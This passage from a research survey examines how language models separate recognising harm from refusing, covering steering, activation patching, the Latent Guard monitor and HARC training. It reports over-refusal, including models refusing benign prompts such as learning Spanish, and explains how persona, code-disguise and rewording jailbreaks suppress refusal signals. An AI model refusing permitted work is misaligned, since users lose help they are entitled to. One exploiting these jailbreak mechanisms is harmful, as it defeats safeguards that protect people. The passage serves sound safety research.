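Ordinary steering doesn't separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse either. Adding the harm direction, measured at the instruction token, makes models refuse harmless requests, just as adding the refusal direction does. Zhao and colleagues therefore needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to different words.

Their solution, the reply inversion task, turns the request into a description of what the user wants and then asks "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognizes harm should now say the more agreeable word. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results in their conference slides with two requests:

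| The user wants to | No steering | Steering with the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

The harm column is the strongest evidence in the study. The vector that makes a model decline an ordinary request also makes it respond "Certainly" here. A general preference for negative or apologetic words would explain only the refusal, whereas a change in the model's estimate of how harmful the request is would explain both effects.

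In the refusal column, the cake result is weak evidence because the model already answered "No" without steering, so a direction with no effect would produce the same cell. The bomb result is more informative, because adding the refusal direction leads the model to deny that a request for a bomb could cause harm, which is the opposite of what a harmfulness signal should do. This also counts against the paper's counterargument, since a direction that represented the model's judgement of harmfulness, even if that judgement was wrong, should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly".

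A reader of the online summary objected to the word "refusal" in this test. In the ordinary steering experiment, a refusal is a reply that contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry", but here it is the answer "No". Since "No" answers the question, the reader argued that the direction had failed to produce a real refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal.

The authors confirmed that the plotted rate is the rate of "No", and said that "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's function. They suggested that models learn during fine-tuning to use certain tokens to decline, and that the direction mostly makes those tokens more likely. They agreed that it would be worth finding out whether models also represent the higher-level idea of declining to answer. They expected that if the prompt did not demand one of two words, the model would sometimes ignore the question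 and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No".

The objection doesn't affect the main result, that the two directions do different things, but it weakens the case that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse. Adding that direction promotes "Sorry" in one setting and "No" in another, even when "No" is the wrong answer, so the direction seems closer to a set of refusal words than to a decision. Swapping the answer key, so that "No" means the prompt could cause harm, would also help. Adding the harm direction should then produce "No". If it still produced "Certainly", the original result would have come from the direction promoting that word.

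Zhao and colleagues also use the instruction token for a monitor called Latent Guard, which classifies a request as harmful if its activation there lies closer to the harmful cluster. They describe the closer cluster as the model's "belief", a strong term for a measure of distance. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, Latent Guard was 75% accurate on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. For some kinds of jailbreak, the refusal signal was weak while the harm signal remained strong, which suggests that those prompts changed the model's response more than its recognition of harm.

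### A re-test on newer models

The reversal test has had one partial replication, in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a study that otherwise relies mainly on patching. Reblitz-Richardson added a harm direction to two newer models, and 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B changed from one judgement to the opposite.

The Llama result did not hold up in a control that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length. The control is needed because a large enough push in almost any direction can disturb a reply. In this control, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's replies and moved them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. An earlier run with the raw difference in means had found no effect, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the vector's small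 size. The strength of the push therefore matters, since a vector that points the right way may still be too short to have an effect.

This makes the best evidence for a causal harm direction less general than it first appeared, though it does not directly contradict Zhao and colleagues, who tested earlier Llama models. Even in Qwen, two thirds of the replies did not change.

The geometric evidence has held up better. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2. Reblitz-Richardson found 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, and the two directions that Llorente-Saguer fitted with different choices of token were about 73 degrees apart. These results are easy to overinterpret because all of the comparisons involve different token positions, and a model might represent the same property differently at different positions.

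Reblitz-Richardson measured the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS at the instruction token and found a cosine of 0.977. This doesn't show that harm and refusal are the same thing at that token, because the two directions came from overlapping sets of requests and were almost bound to agree. The standard procedure has the same problem, since it uses the same harmful and harmless prompts for both directions and changes only the position. The reversal test and the behaviour of the mistaken groups justify calling one vector "harm" and the other "refusal", and the angle between the vectors adds little to that evidence.

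Comparing a model before and after chat training provides separate evidence. Reblitz-Richardson applied the refusal contrast to OLMo-3 at both stages and found a cosine of 0.155 between the two resulting directions. Chat training alters many of a model's representations, but directions that separate moral from neutral text kept a cosine of about 0.76. The refusal direction therefore seems to be largely a product of chat training, whereas much of what the model represents about right and wrong existed before it. If so, a model can represent much of what it needs to recognise harm long before it learns to refuse.

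### Several kinds of refusal

There is also evidence against a single refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. Some were safety refusals, such as refusing hate speech or help with crime. Others were refusals of requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person with a body. One kind was needless refusal of benign prompts from XSTest. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

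Despite this, adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. As the strength of the added direction increased, refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, from citing a policy to asking for missing information. With the safety direction removed, however, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in several categories unrelated to safety, so those refusals must depend partly on something else. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations into simpler features and found a core set that many kinds of refusal share, plus features specific to each kind.

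The cosines are weaker evidence of a shared core than they appear, because Joad and colleagues subtracted the average of the same pool of benign prompts for ten of the 11 categories. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, crime and benign prompts are all equally far apart. They then form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the benign corner meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. A cosine of 0.5, the middle of the reported range, could therefore arise even if hate speech and crime had nothing in common except that both differ from the benign pool. The similar effects of steering are much better evidence of a shared component.

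Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared how the same model refuses harmful requests with how it refuses questions about itself, such as a request for its system prompt. The directions that separate each kind of refusal from neutral questions were about 75 degrees apart. To check that this result did not come from using the same neutral questions in both comparisons, they also fitted a direction that separates the two kinds of refusal from each other. The neutral questions fell in the middle, as expected if the two kinds lie in different places. But with only ten prompts per category for fitting, many other directions would have separated them equally well.

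They then added the harmful-request direction while the model responded to questions about itself, most of which it already declined to answer. The rate of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while adding random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. The model kept refusing but gave different reasons. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, it originally introduced itself as Gemma, an AI assistant. After steering, it said that it would not help with illegal or harmful activities.

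Another of their experiments makes it less plausible that this result comes from the model inferring that the user is a criminal. When they raised the activity of features associated with harmful requests, the model refused 8 of 50 ordinary questions. In one case, it declined to give instructions for learning Spanish and called this "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". It's hard to believe that the model had inferred a malicious purpose from that request. The features probably made the language of safety refusals available, and the model produced a justification to match. A refusal that mentions harm is therefore poor evidence that the model recognized any.

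These results also complicate Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are fairly consistent across categories of harm. Both can be right, because Zhao and colleagues compared only categories of harm, and in Joad and colleagues' data the safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled other refusals.

### Training harm and refusal to act together

If a model can recognize harm and still answer, developers have a reason to link recognition to refusal. Chua and colleagues first measured how separate the two are. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 of 32 and falls through layers 20 to 28. How distinct the two directions are therefore depends on the layer as well as the token.

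They also computed both directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. For refusal, they compared a refusal with a harmful answer to the same request, so the request could not contribute to the difference. In a late layer, each reply direction stayed aligned with the prompt direction of the same name and was nearly perpendicular to the other one. This partly answers the worry about token positions, because if position alone explained the separation, the two harm directions should have differed from each other as much as harm differed from refusal. However, the reply directions could simply represent the words "I'm sorry" or the start of a harmful answer, which the model has already written by that stage.

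Chua and colleagues then looked at successful jailbreaks. Prompts that assign the model a persona activated the harm direction but not the refusal direction, consistent with Zhao and colleagues' account. Prompts that disguise a request as code activated neither. Prompts rewritten to sound acceptable activated the harm direction weakly and the refusal direction strongly, yet the model answered them, which suggests that the refusal direction does not faithfully record the decision to refuse. Harm signals returned once the model was writing its answer, which the paper interprets as the model recognising the harm too late to change its response.

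Their training method, HARC, pushes both signals up on harmful prompts. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the instruction token and the harm direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the post-instruction token and the refusal direction. The penalty on a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target level. The penalty disappears only when both cosines reach m. On a harmless prompt, the penalty is

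max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

which disappears when neither cosine is positive. A matching pair of penalties applies to the reply, and further terms teach the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and to keep its normal behaviour on benign ones.

After training, jailbreaks succeeded on average less than a quarter as often as before in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and both models needlessly refused fewer requests. The harm and refusal directions became much more similar in the layers that the method targets. This evidence doesn't show that the coupling caused all of the improvement, because one of the terms trains the model directly on refusals.

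This kind of training makes intent harder to locate. It deliberately removes cases in which a model recognizes harm but doesn't refuse, and those cases made it possible to tell the two signals apart. It also ties refusal more closely to whatever the harm direction represents, which may partly be dangerous subjects. Chua and colleagues computed that direction from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. They measured it at the last token of the request, so the full stops at the end of AdvBench requests may also contribute to it.

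### Harm or dangerous subject matter

The four groups of requests in Zhao and colleagues' study differ in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses, but topic doesn't vary independently of harmfulness. A harmful request is usually about a dangerous subject whether or not the model answers it. Many of the harmless requests that models refuse are about safe subjects, such as stopping a Python process. A detector of dangerous subjects would therefore separate harmful requests from harmless ones regardless of the model's response, which is the same pattern found at the instruction token.

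The reversal test doesn't exclude this reading. If steering makes a cake seem more like a weapon, the model should answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request could cause harm. The test therefore separates recognising danger from refusing, but it doesn't show whether the model is recognising a dangerous subject, a likely harmful consequence or a harmful purpose.

Some evidence suggests that a model identifies a request's subject matter before it represents the request as harmful. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku contribute to particular words in its replies. In one example, the user gives the letters of "bomb" separately and asks how to make one. The model combines the letters, which activates features for bombs and weapons. These activate features for harmful requests and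 refusals, which promote "I", the first word of the refusal. The researchers also found evidence that, during fine-tuning, the model forms a general feature for harmful requests from more specific ones learned in pretraining.

A chain of features from bombs to harmful requests to refusal supports the distinction between harm and refusal, but none of those features has to represent what the user wants. A bomb-disposal trainee's question could activate the same weapon features. This example can't show whether the model also takes purpose into account, because the request doesn't give one.

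*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a similar effect in the much smaller Gemma-2-2b. The researchers wrote three prompts that the model normally answers but that are close to the border between compliance and refusal. When they strengthened a feature for infectious disease on a question about a laboratory experiment, the model gave a refusal that matched that subject. Changing the represented topic was enough to change the response, although nothing in the text about the user's purpose had changed.

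Zhao and colleagues' own finding that harm directions vary by risk category fits this picture. Suppose that the direction for category c is

v_c = h + t_c

where h is common to all harmful requests and t_c is specific to fraud, violence or another subject. Averaging over categories reduces the differences among the t_c terms, but it doesn't remove what they share, such as being further from cookery and homework than the benign set is. Even h could represent a broad idea of forbidden subjects. Variation between categories doesn't prove this, because harm itself takes different forms, and a model might reasonably represent financial loss and physical injury differently. But it gives little reason to assume that the common part is malice.

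When directions for seven categories of harm in Olmo 3 7B all use Alpaca as the benign set, those for violence, financial crime, other non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons lie fairly close together, while the privacy direction is farther from them. This arrangement holds through training and in the final chat model, but it is already broadly visible when the weights are still random. At least some of the apparent structure of harm in such comparisons may therefore come from vocabulary.

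On the other side, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, report that harm has almost no separate categories in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained 55 probes on subjects from employment scams to weapons and asked how many axes were needed to account for 95% of the squared length of the probe directions. In all but one layer, the answer was one. If 55 directions of equal length all have cosine c with each other, the share on the first axis is

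c + (1 − c) / 55

so a share of 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95. The directions would be nearly identical, and the t_c terms would hardly matter.

The design probably explains much of this. Each probe compared ten harmful questions with ten Alpaca prompts. The harmful questions all came from one collection, so every probe could learn the same difference between that collection and Alpaca. The words that most strongly activated the probes support this explanation. Nine of the top ten were the same for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". These words don't suggest a general concept of harm, let alone malicious intent. On new data consisting of harmful requests and school maths problems, average accuracy fell from about 90% to 65%, or 60% for probes on the residual stream. A common direction can therefore be as uninformative about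 intent as separate ones.

Refusals are also an unreliable guide to the user's purpose. Reblitz-Richardson gave OLMo-3 requests whose harm lay in the user's intent, at four levels of increasing severity. The model refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B refused nine out of ten in a comparable test. OLMo-3 may not represent these purposes, or it may represent them without refusing, but a direction computed from its refusals would miss them in either case.

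A version of the reversal test could address intent more directly by also asking the model whether the user wants to hurt someone. The present question is whether a request could cause harm. In Anthropic's example of household chemicals, a model can truthfully answer yes to that question when the request is about dangerous gases, even though most people who ask mean no harm. The question about the user's intent should usually get a different answer. With the topic held fixed, a direction that represents malicious intent should change the answer about intent, including on requests the model would answer whether or not the user was malicious, while a direction for dangerous subjects should mainly change the answer about harm.

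## Swapping activations between the two requests of a pair

Activation patching copies activations from the model's run on one request of a pair into its run on the other and measures how much the output changes. This tests which of the model's own activations make it treat the two requests differently, which neither probing nor steering shows.

### One patch, worked through

Take the knife requests that end in "so that I can kill my sister" and "so that I can teach my sister". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of the model, which for this pair gives the following procedure:

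1. Check that both requests have the same number of tokens and that every token except the changed verb lines up.
2. Run the model on the malicious request and save its activations.
3. Run it on the benign request and record the output.
4. Run the benign request again, but replace one activation with its saved counterpart. This can be the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of a feed-forward block, or the output of one attention head. (An attention block contains several heads, each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own way.)
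5. Calculate how much of the difference between the two original outputs the replacement reproduces.

The output is usually a difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If a refusal starts with "I" and a helpful answer with "Choose", the measure is

L = logit("I") − logit("Choose")

and the normalized effect of a patch is

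E = (L_patched − L_benign) / (L_malicious − L_benign)

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change L, and an effect of 1 means it moved L to its value on the malicious request. Suppose L is −6 on the benign request and 4 on the malicious one, and patching one head raises the benign value to −1. Then E = (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.5. The patch closes half the gap, but even an effect this large can leave the reply unchanged, because L is still negative and the model still gives "Choose" a higher probability than "I".

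Researchers often repeat this for every layer and position. When the requests differ in a single token, two corners of the grid always have an effect of 1, because copying the vector for "kill" before the first layer changes the word itself, and copying the vector at the last position after the final layer copies the output. The patches in between show the route by which the changed word affects the reply. The grid looks much the same whether the model combines the word's meaning with the rest of the sentence to form something like an inferred purpose or simply carries the word to the last position, where it triggers a refusal.

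### Why the swap has to run both ways

The reverse swap copies a benign activation into the malicious run to measure how much of the gap this removes. If the same head's benign output lowers L from 4 to 2, it removes (4 − 2) / 10 = 0.2 of the gap, compared with 0.5 for the swap in the other direction.

The two numbers can differ because copying malicious activations into the benign run tests whether a component is sufficient to cause a refusal, while the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary. Suppose that either of two heads can trigger a refusal alone. Copying one head's malicious output into the benign run produces a refusal, but copying one head's benign output into the malicious run doesn't prevent one, because the other head still triggers it. If a refusal requires both heads, the first swap doesn't produce a refusal and the second prevents it.

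An early use of patching to study refusal ran into this problem. In December 2023, Arditi and Obeso reported in *Refusal mechanisms*, a LessWrong forum post, that patching a small set of attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat was enough to make it refuse harmless requests. Arditi later described the reverse experiment in a comment. With the heads set to their outputs on a harmless prompt, the model still strongly refused harmful prompts, so other pathways must also lead to refusal.

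The answer can also depend on the layer. Reblitz-Richardson patched Llama-3.1-8B with 36 pairs of requests near the border between compliance and refusal, and measured an internal refusal score. At layer 16, adding harmful content raised the score by 0.142, while removing it had no clear effect (−0.014, 95% interval −0.084 to 0.052). Removing harmful content at layers 8, 12 and 14 did lower the score. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model commits to a refusal before layer 16. Someone who had run only the removal test at layer 16 could have concluded that harmful content plays no part.

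### The measured output decides what a patch finds

Patching ranks components by their effect on the chosen output, so when that output is a refusal logit, the highest-scoring components are the ones that most affect refusal, whatever they represent. Some may respond to the word "kill", and others may act only after earlier components have effectively determined that the model will refuse. A component that represents malicious intent but affects only the tone of the reply would score close to zero. Finding components that represent intent requires an output that changes with intent even when refusal doesn't, such as the answer to a question about what the user wants.

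Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between two tokens' logits, because this cancels anything that raises both equally. They advise against using probability, which can miss components that work against the measured answer. In their example, the small model GPT-2 has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. After they altered the prompt, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03. A head that suppresses this answer could lower the probability by at most 0.03, and one of the two known suppressing heads was missed. The same would happen with a component that suppresses refusal in a benign request, because the probability of refusal is already close to zero.

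### Heads that attend to the changed word

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, patched 51 pairs of the kind that swaps an object, such as "bomb" for "model". They looked for attention heads that detect harm and chose them by a score that, for a single changed word, is

D = average over pairs of [A_harmful(last → changed word) − A_neutral(last → changed word)]

where A is the amount of attention that the head pays from the last token of the prompt to the changed word. Heads with the highest scores attend much more to "bomb" than to "model". Chu and colleagues call these harmful detection heads. They separately identified refusal heads, whose output while the model writes its reply points along the average difference between refusals and helpful answers.

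They then swapped only the detection heads' output between the two runs and measured how much of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution this explained:

| Model | Neutral output into harmful run | Harmful output into neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |

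In five of the six models, the detection heads clearly influence the refusal heads in both directions. The effect is larger in every model when the harmful output goes into the neutral run, as one would expect if the refusal heads also receive harm signals from elsewhere. In Llama 3, most of the signal must take another route. The experiment's four conditions don't include a swap of randomly chosen heads, though Chu and colleagues did use random heads as a control when they deleted components.

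The selection rule favours heads that detect particular words. It gives high scores to heads that attend directly to the word that differs, so a head that detects the names of weapons would score high. A head that draws on a purpose already inferred at some later position would score low, even if it strongly affected refusal. The pairs can't correct for this because swapping the object also changes the topic, so the swaps establish only a path from an alarming noun to a refusal.

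To check whether the detection heads respond to anything that merely sounds dangerous, Chu and colleagues measured how strongly the heads push towards refusal at the end of the prompt. In Qwen3, the average was 0.276 on AdvBench's harmful requests, 0.082 on OR-Bench's benign but harmful-sounding ones and 0.049 on neutral prompts. They take this to rule out surface toxicity as the cause. The result counts against a simple reaction to alarming words, but AdvBench and OR-Bench also differ in style, and the test still measures a push towards refusal.

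Llama 2 is harder to fit into this account. It refused 69% of a sample of OR-Bench's benign prompts, yet its detection heads gave a slightly weaker signal on prompts from that collection (0.017) than on neutral ones (0.020). Either other components cause most of these needless refusals, or the signal poorly predicts what the model will do.

### Patching only part of an activation

A full patch carries over every difference between the requests. A narrower patch copies only the part that lies in a chosen subspace, meaning a set of directions and everything that can be built from them:

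x_patched = x_benign + P(x_malicious − x_benign)

where P is the matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and discards the rest. The full patch is the special case in which P discards nothing.

Reblitz-Richardson used such patches to ask what refusal depends on in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The subspaces came from the differences between moral and neutral text, such as a sentence about returning extra change to a cashier and one about merely counting it. The patches themselves used 42 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. For each patch, Reblitz-Richardson recorded two internal scores just before the reply. One was the projection onto the refusal direction, and the other was the projection onto a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements. The transfer coefficient is the share of the full patch's effect that a patch restricted to k directions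 reproduces:

R(k) = effect of patching k directions / effect of the full patch

| Moral directions patched | Transfer to moral judgement | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. A single harm direction transferred 0.33 to refusal, and random directions transferred almost nothing. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this to mean that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow perception of harm, not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. About 76% of the full patch's effect on refusal lies outside the 16 moral directions.

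The difference between the two columns is uncertain. At 16 directions the gap is 0.42, but Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for it. A related comparison, using a three-dimensional moral subspace built from three datasets, has a gap of 0.21 with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to settle the matter. The plateau for refusal has better support, because it appeared in the original 23 pairs and, less clearly, in 19 new ones. Both analyses use the same set of pairs for the judgement column, so the new pairs do not test whether that result replicates.

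Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, patched at layer 12, transfer was 0.85 to refusal and 0.79 to judgement, so refusal in that model seems to draw on moral content broadly. Layer depth explains some of the contrast with OLMo-3, whose main results come from layer 16. At layer 12, OLMo-3's transfer was 0.43 to refusal and 0.53 to judgement, a much smaller gap than at layer 16. Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two models, but 19 pairs were too few to classify it.

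A shift in the internal refusal score is also a poor guide to which requests the model would decline, since OLMo-3 rarely refused requests whose harm lay in the user's intent (about 17% at the top severity). Reblitz-Richardson regards this low rate as consistent with a refusal mechanism that responds to surface harm.

For the question of intent, the pairs themselves are the main limitation. Reblitz-Richardson illustrates them with this example:

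- "Help me plan how to embezzle funds from my employer without getting caught."
- "Help me plan how to handle my employer's funds honestly and keep clean records."

The two users want different things, but their requests also ask for different tasks, one about theft and one about bookkeeping. A full answer to the first would be more harmful, only the first mentions getting caught, and only the second contains the word "honestly". Another example pairs making a toxin with storing cleaning products, which changes the subject even more. The 76% outside the moral directions could contain any of these differences.

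The harm direction has the same weakness, because Reblitz-Richardson computed it from pairs like these. Unsurprisingly, it carries a good part of the effect when the patches swap activations within the same kind of pair. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that refusal and moral judgement depend on different parts of the difference between the requests, but it does not show whether the part that affects refusal concerns the user's aim, the task or the vocabulary.

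### A patch can open a pathway the model does not use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) identified a problem specific to narrow patches. A direction can mix two components, neither of which is a problem alone. The "disconnected" component differs between the prompts but has no influence on the output. The "dormant" component could influence the output but hardly differs between the prompts.

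Suppose an activation has a disconnected number first and a dormant number second. The benign request sits at (0, 0) and the malicious one at (4, 0), and each unit of the second number would raise the refusal logit by 3. Copying the whole activation changes only the first number, so the output stays the same. Now patch only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The malicious activation has a projection of 4/√2 on this direction, so the patched activation is

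(0, 0) + (4/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2)

The second number is now 2, a value neither request produces in a normal run, and the refusal logit rises by 6. A researcher would report that the diagonal direction carries the information behind refusal, although the model never uses it that way.

Comparing the narrow patch with the full one reveals the problem in this example, because only the narrow patch has an effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points to the same pattern in the 2023 paper's results for the name task, where patching one direction in a feed-forward block reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole block increased it by 8%. Checking for abnormally large edits would not reveal the problem, since a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the activations. In the example, the patch has a length of about 2.8, and the full difference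 has a length of 4.

Researchers disagree about how to treat such cases. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that these effects can still be meaningful. It also notes that a direction that the 2023 paper validated had a larger effect than the full patch at the same site. This can happen legitimately if other parts of the full patch have the opposite effect. A larger effect from a narrow patch than from the full one is therefore a reason to investigate the direction, but not enough to dismiss it.

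Reblitz-Richardson's results look fairly safe from this illusion. The moral directions came from a separate set of texts, not from a search for the largest effect on refusal. In the original 23 pairs, patching the three-dimensional moral subspace moved the refusal score by 0.028, and patching everything outside it moved the score by 0.064. These sum to 0.092, close to the full patch's 0.083, so the narrow patch does not seem to have added an effect of its own.

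### Redundancy, compensation and training

A component may be important even if swapping its activations has only a small effect. Other components may carry the same signal. They may also change their output in response to the swap and restore the original behaviour, which researchers call the Hydra effect.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, steered a single attention head in Gemma-2-9B towards refusal and found little reduction in harmful answers. They attribute this to the Hydra effect, in which other heads compensate for the change. But they also found that the heads had roughly equal effects, so redundancy alone would be enough to explain the result. Recording the other heads' outputs before and after the intervention would distinguish the two explanations, since only compensation requires those outputs to change.

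Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the components behind refusal depend on training. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, each in three ways. The first trains the model to imitate example answers. The second also trains it to write out its reasoning before deciding whether to help. The third, ORPO, trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts and measured the normalized change in a logit difference between refusal and compliance.

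In Llama, an attention head in layer 30 reduced refusal after all three kinds of training, with an effect of −0.33 after imitation, −0.20 after training on reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. Training on reasoning moved most of the effect to a feed-forward block in layer 31 (+0.90). In Gemma, imitation and ORPO spread the effect almost evenly over the components tested, at 0.24 to 0.47 each, while training on reasoning made it uneven, with one block strongly reducing refusal. In Qwen3, feed-forward blocks had the largest effects after all three kinds of training.

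A map of refusal in one chat model may therefore reflect its developer's training more than how language models in general recognize malice. The comparison between training methods is imperfect because ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other two used 20,000. Some of the maps are also unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts for Gemma, the rank correlation between component rankings was only 0.45 after imitation and 0.39 after ORPO. In two runs of one Gemma model under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

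Nearly all the trained models showed some effect at the first layer. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that harm concepts date from pretraining, but patching doesn't support that conclusion. The residual stream at that depth contains little besides the words themselves, so a patch there may only swap one request's vocabulary for the other's. Their prompts were the unmatched ones that Arditi and colleagues had used for the refusal direction.

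### Noise, replacement and the choice of word

Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the important words instead of using a second request, then test which saved activations restore the output. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words with similar ones, as in a matched pair, and found that the two methods often identified different parts of the model. When GPT-2 XL completed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, the peak effect of restoring activations in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. The methods also identified different attention heads on the name task.

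Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal processing. In ordinary sentences of the name task, the heads that copy the answer give 58% of their attention to the right name. When a name is replaced, the pattern stays the same with the names exchanged, but noise splits the attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring a group of earlier heads recovered the whole logit difference after replacement but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever the tokens can be aligned, which supports using matched requests.

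Patching several layers at once can also be misleading. In the factual task, restoring a window of neighbouring layers together gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring them one at a time. Such an effect comes from the window as a whole, so it can't be attributed to the layer at its centre.

Which word is replaced matters just as much. In the name task, changing the second mention of "John" revealed only one of the three main heads that copy the answer, while changing the earlier names revealed all three with almost every method. Each replacement traces different information through the same model. In request pairs, changing "bomb" to "model" traces the object, while changing "kill my sister" to "teach my sister" traces the stated purpose. Both traces may lead to the same refusal heads. A head that matters for both pairs is more likely to help produce refusals,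 while a head that matters only for the second pair is a better candidate for representing purpose.

### Current standards for locating a variable

The most developed standard for claims of this kind requires the researcher to predict the result of a swap in advance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to find causal variables inside language models. A causal variable is a quantity in a simple model of the task, such as the carried digit in an addition. The simple model predicts what the answer should become if that variable alone took its value from another input. Entrants submit the features that they believe encode the variable. The organizers then swap those features between inputs, using test examples that the entrants haven't seen, and count how often the language model gives the predicted answer.

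In one of the tasks, the entrant must isolate a city's country, continent or language from the other two attributes, which is much like separating intent from topic. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the entire activation gave the predicted answer 47% to 53% of the time, averaged over layers. An established method that learns a rotation of the activation space scored 58% to 75%, and the best submission scored 70% to 84%. Copying the entire activation is thus a poor way to isolate one of several properties that occur together, even for plain facts about cities.

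Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive mapping from activations to features can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, so a high score from such a method needs further controls. A simpler submission, without the extra network layer, did about as well on most tasks.

None of the competition's tasks involve intent or harm. To apply its standard to requests, researchers would have to treat intent and topic as separate variables and predict a different answer for each swap. With the knife pair and a refusal logit, swapping the user's purpose and swapping the word "kill" should both produce a refusal, so even a perfect score would fit either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers need requests in which topic and intent vary independently.

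## Steering with the direction and judging what the change shows

Steering pushes a model's activations along one direction while the request stays unchanged, so any change in the reply comes from the push. It is much harder to establish what the push changed in the model's understanding of the request.

### Adding a direction or projecting it out

To add a direction v, the researcher divides it by its length to get a unit vector v̂, then changes each chosen activation to

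x′ = x + c · s · v̂

where s is a unit of strength and c is the dose. A negative c pushes the opposite way. To project the direction out, the researcher subtracts whatever component the activation already has along it:

x′ = x − (x · v̂) v̂

In the toy example, where the first coordinate is intent and the second is topic, a malicious request about explosives is at (1, 3). With v̂ = (1, 0), adding two units of v̂ moves the request to (3, 3), and projecting out v̂ moves it to (0, 3). Projection does almost nothing to a request whose intent coordinate is already near zero, so tests on benign requests have to add the direction.

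The unit used to measure steering strength matters when comparing models or directions. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered models towards concepts such as Paris. Across the Qwen3 models, the length of the raw difference in means varied from 12% to 27% of the activation's length. Larger models seemed easier to steer, but that trend disappeared when the push was a fixed fraction of the activation's length.

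In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) instead set s to the standard deviation of the activations along v̂. The two units are not interchangeable. If activations have a standard deviation of 4 along the tested direction and 1 along a random one, a dose of 1 gives a push of length 4 along the tested direction and 1 along the random one.

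Steering vectors of equal length can have different effects. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates the change in an activation's angle from the change in its length, while ordinary addition mixes the two. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation turns it by 27 degrees if the activation has length 10, but by only 6 degrees if it has length 50.

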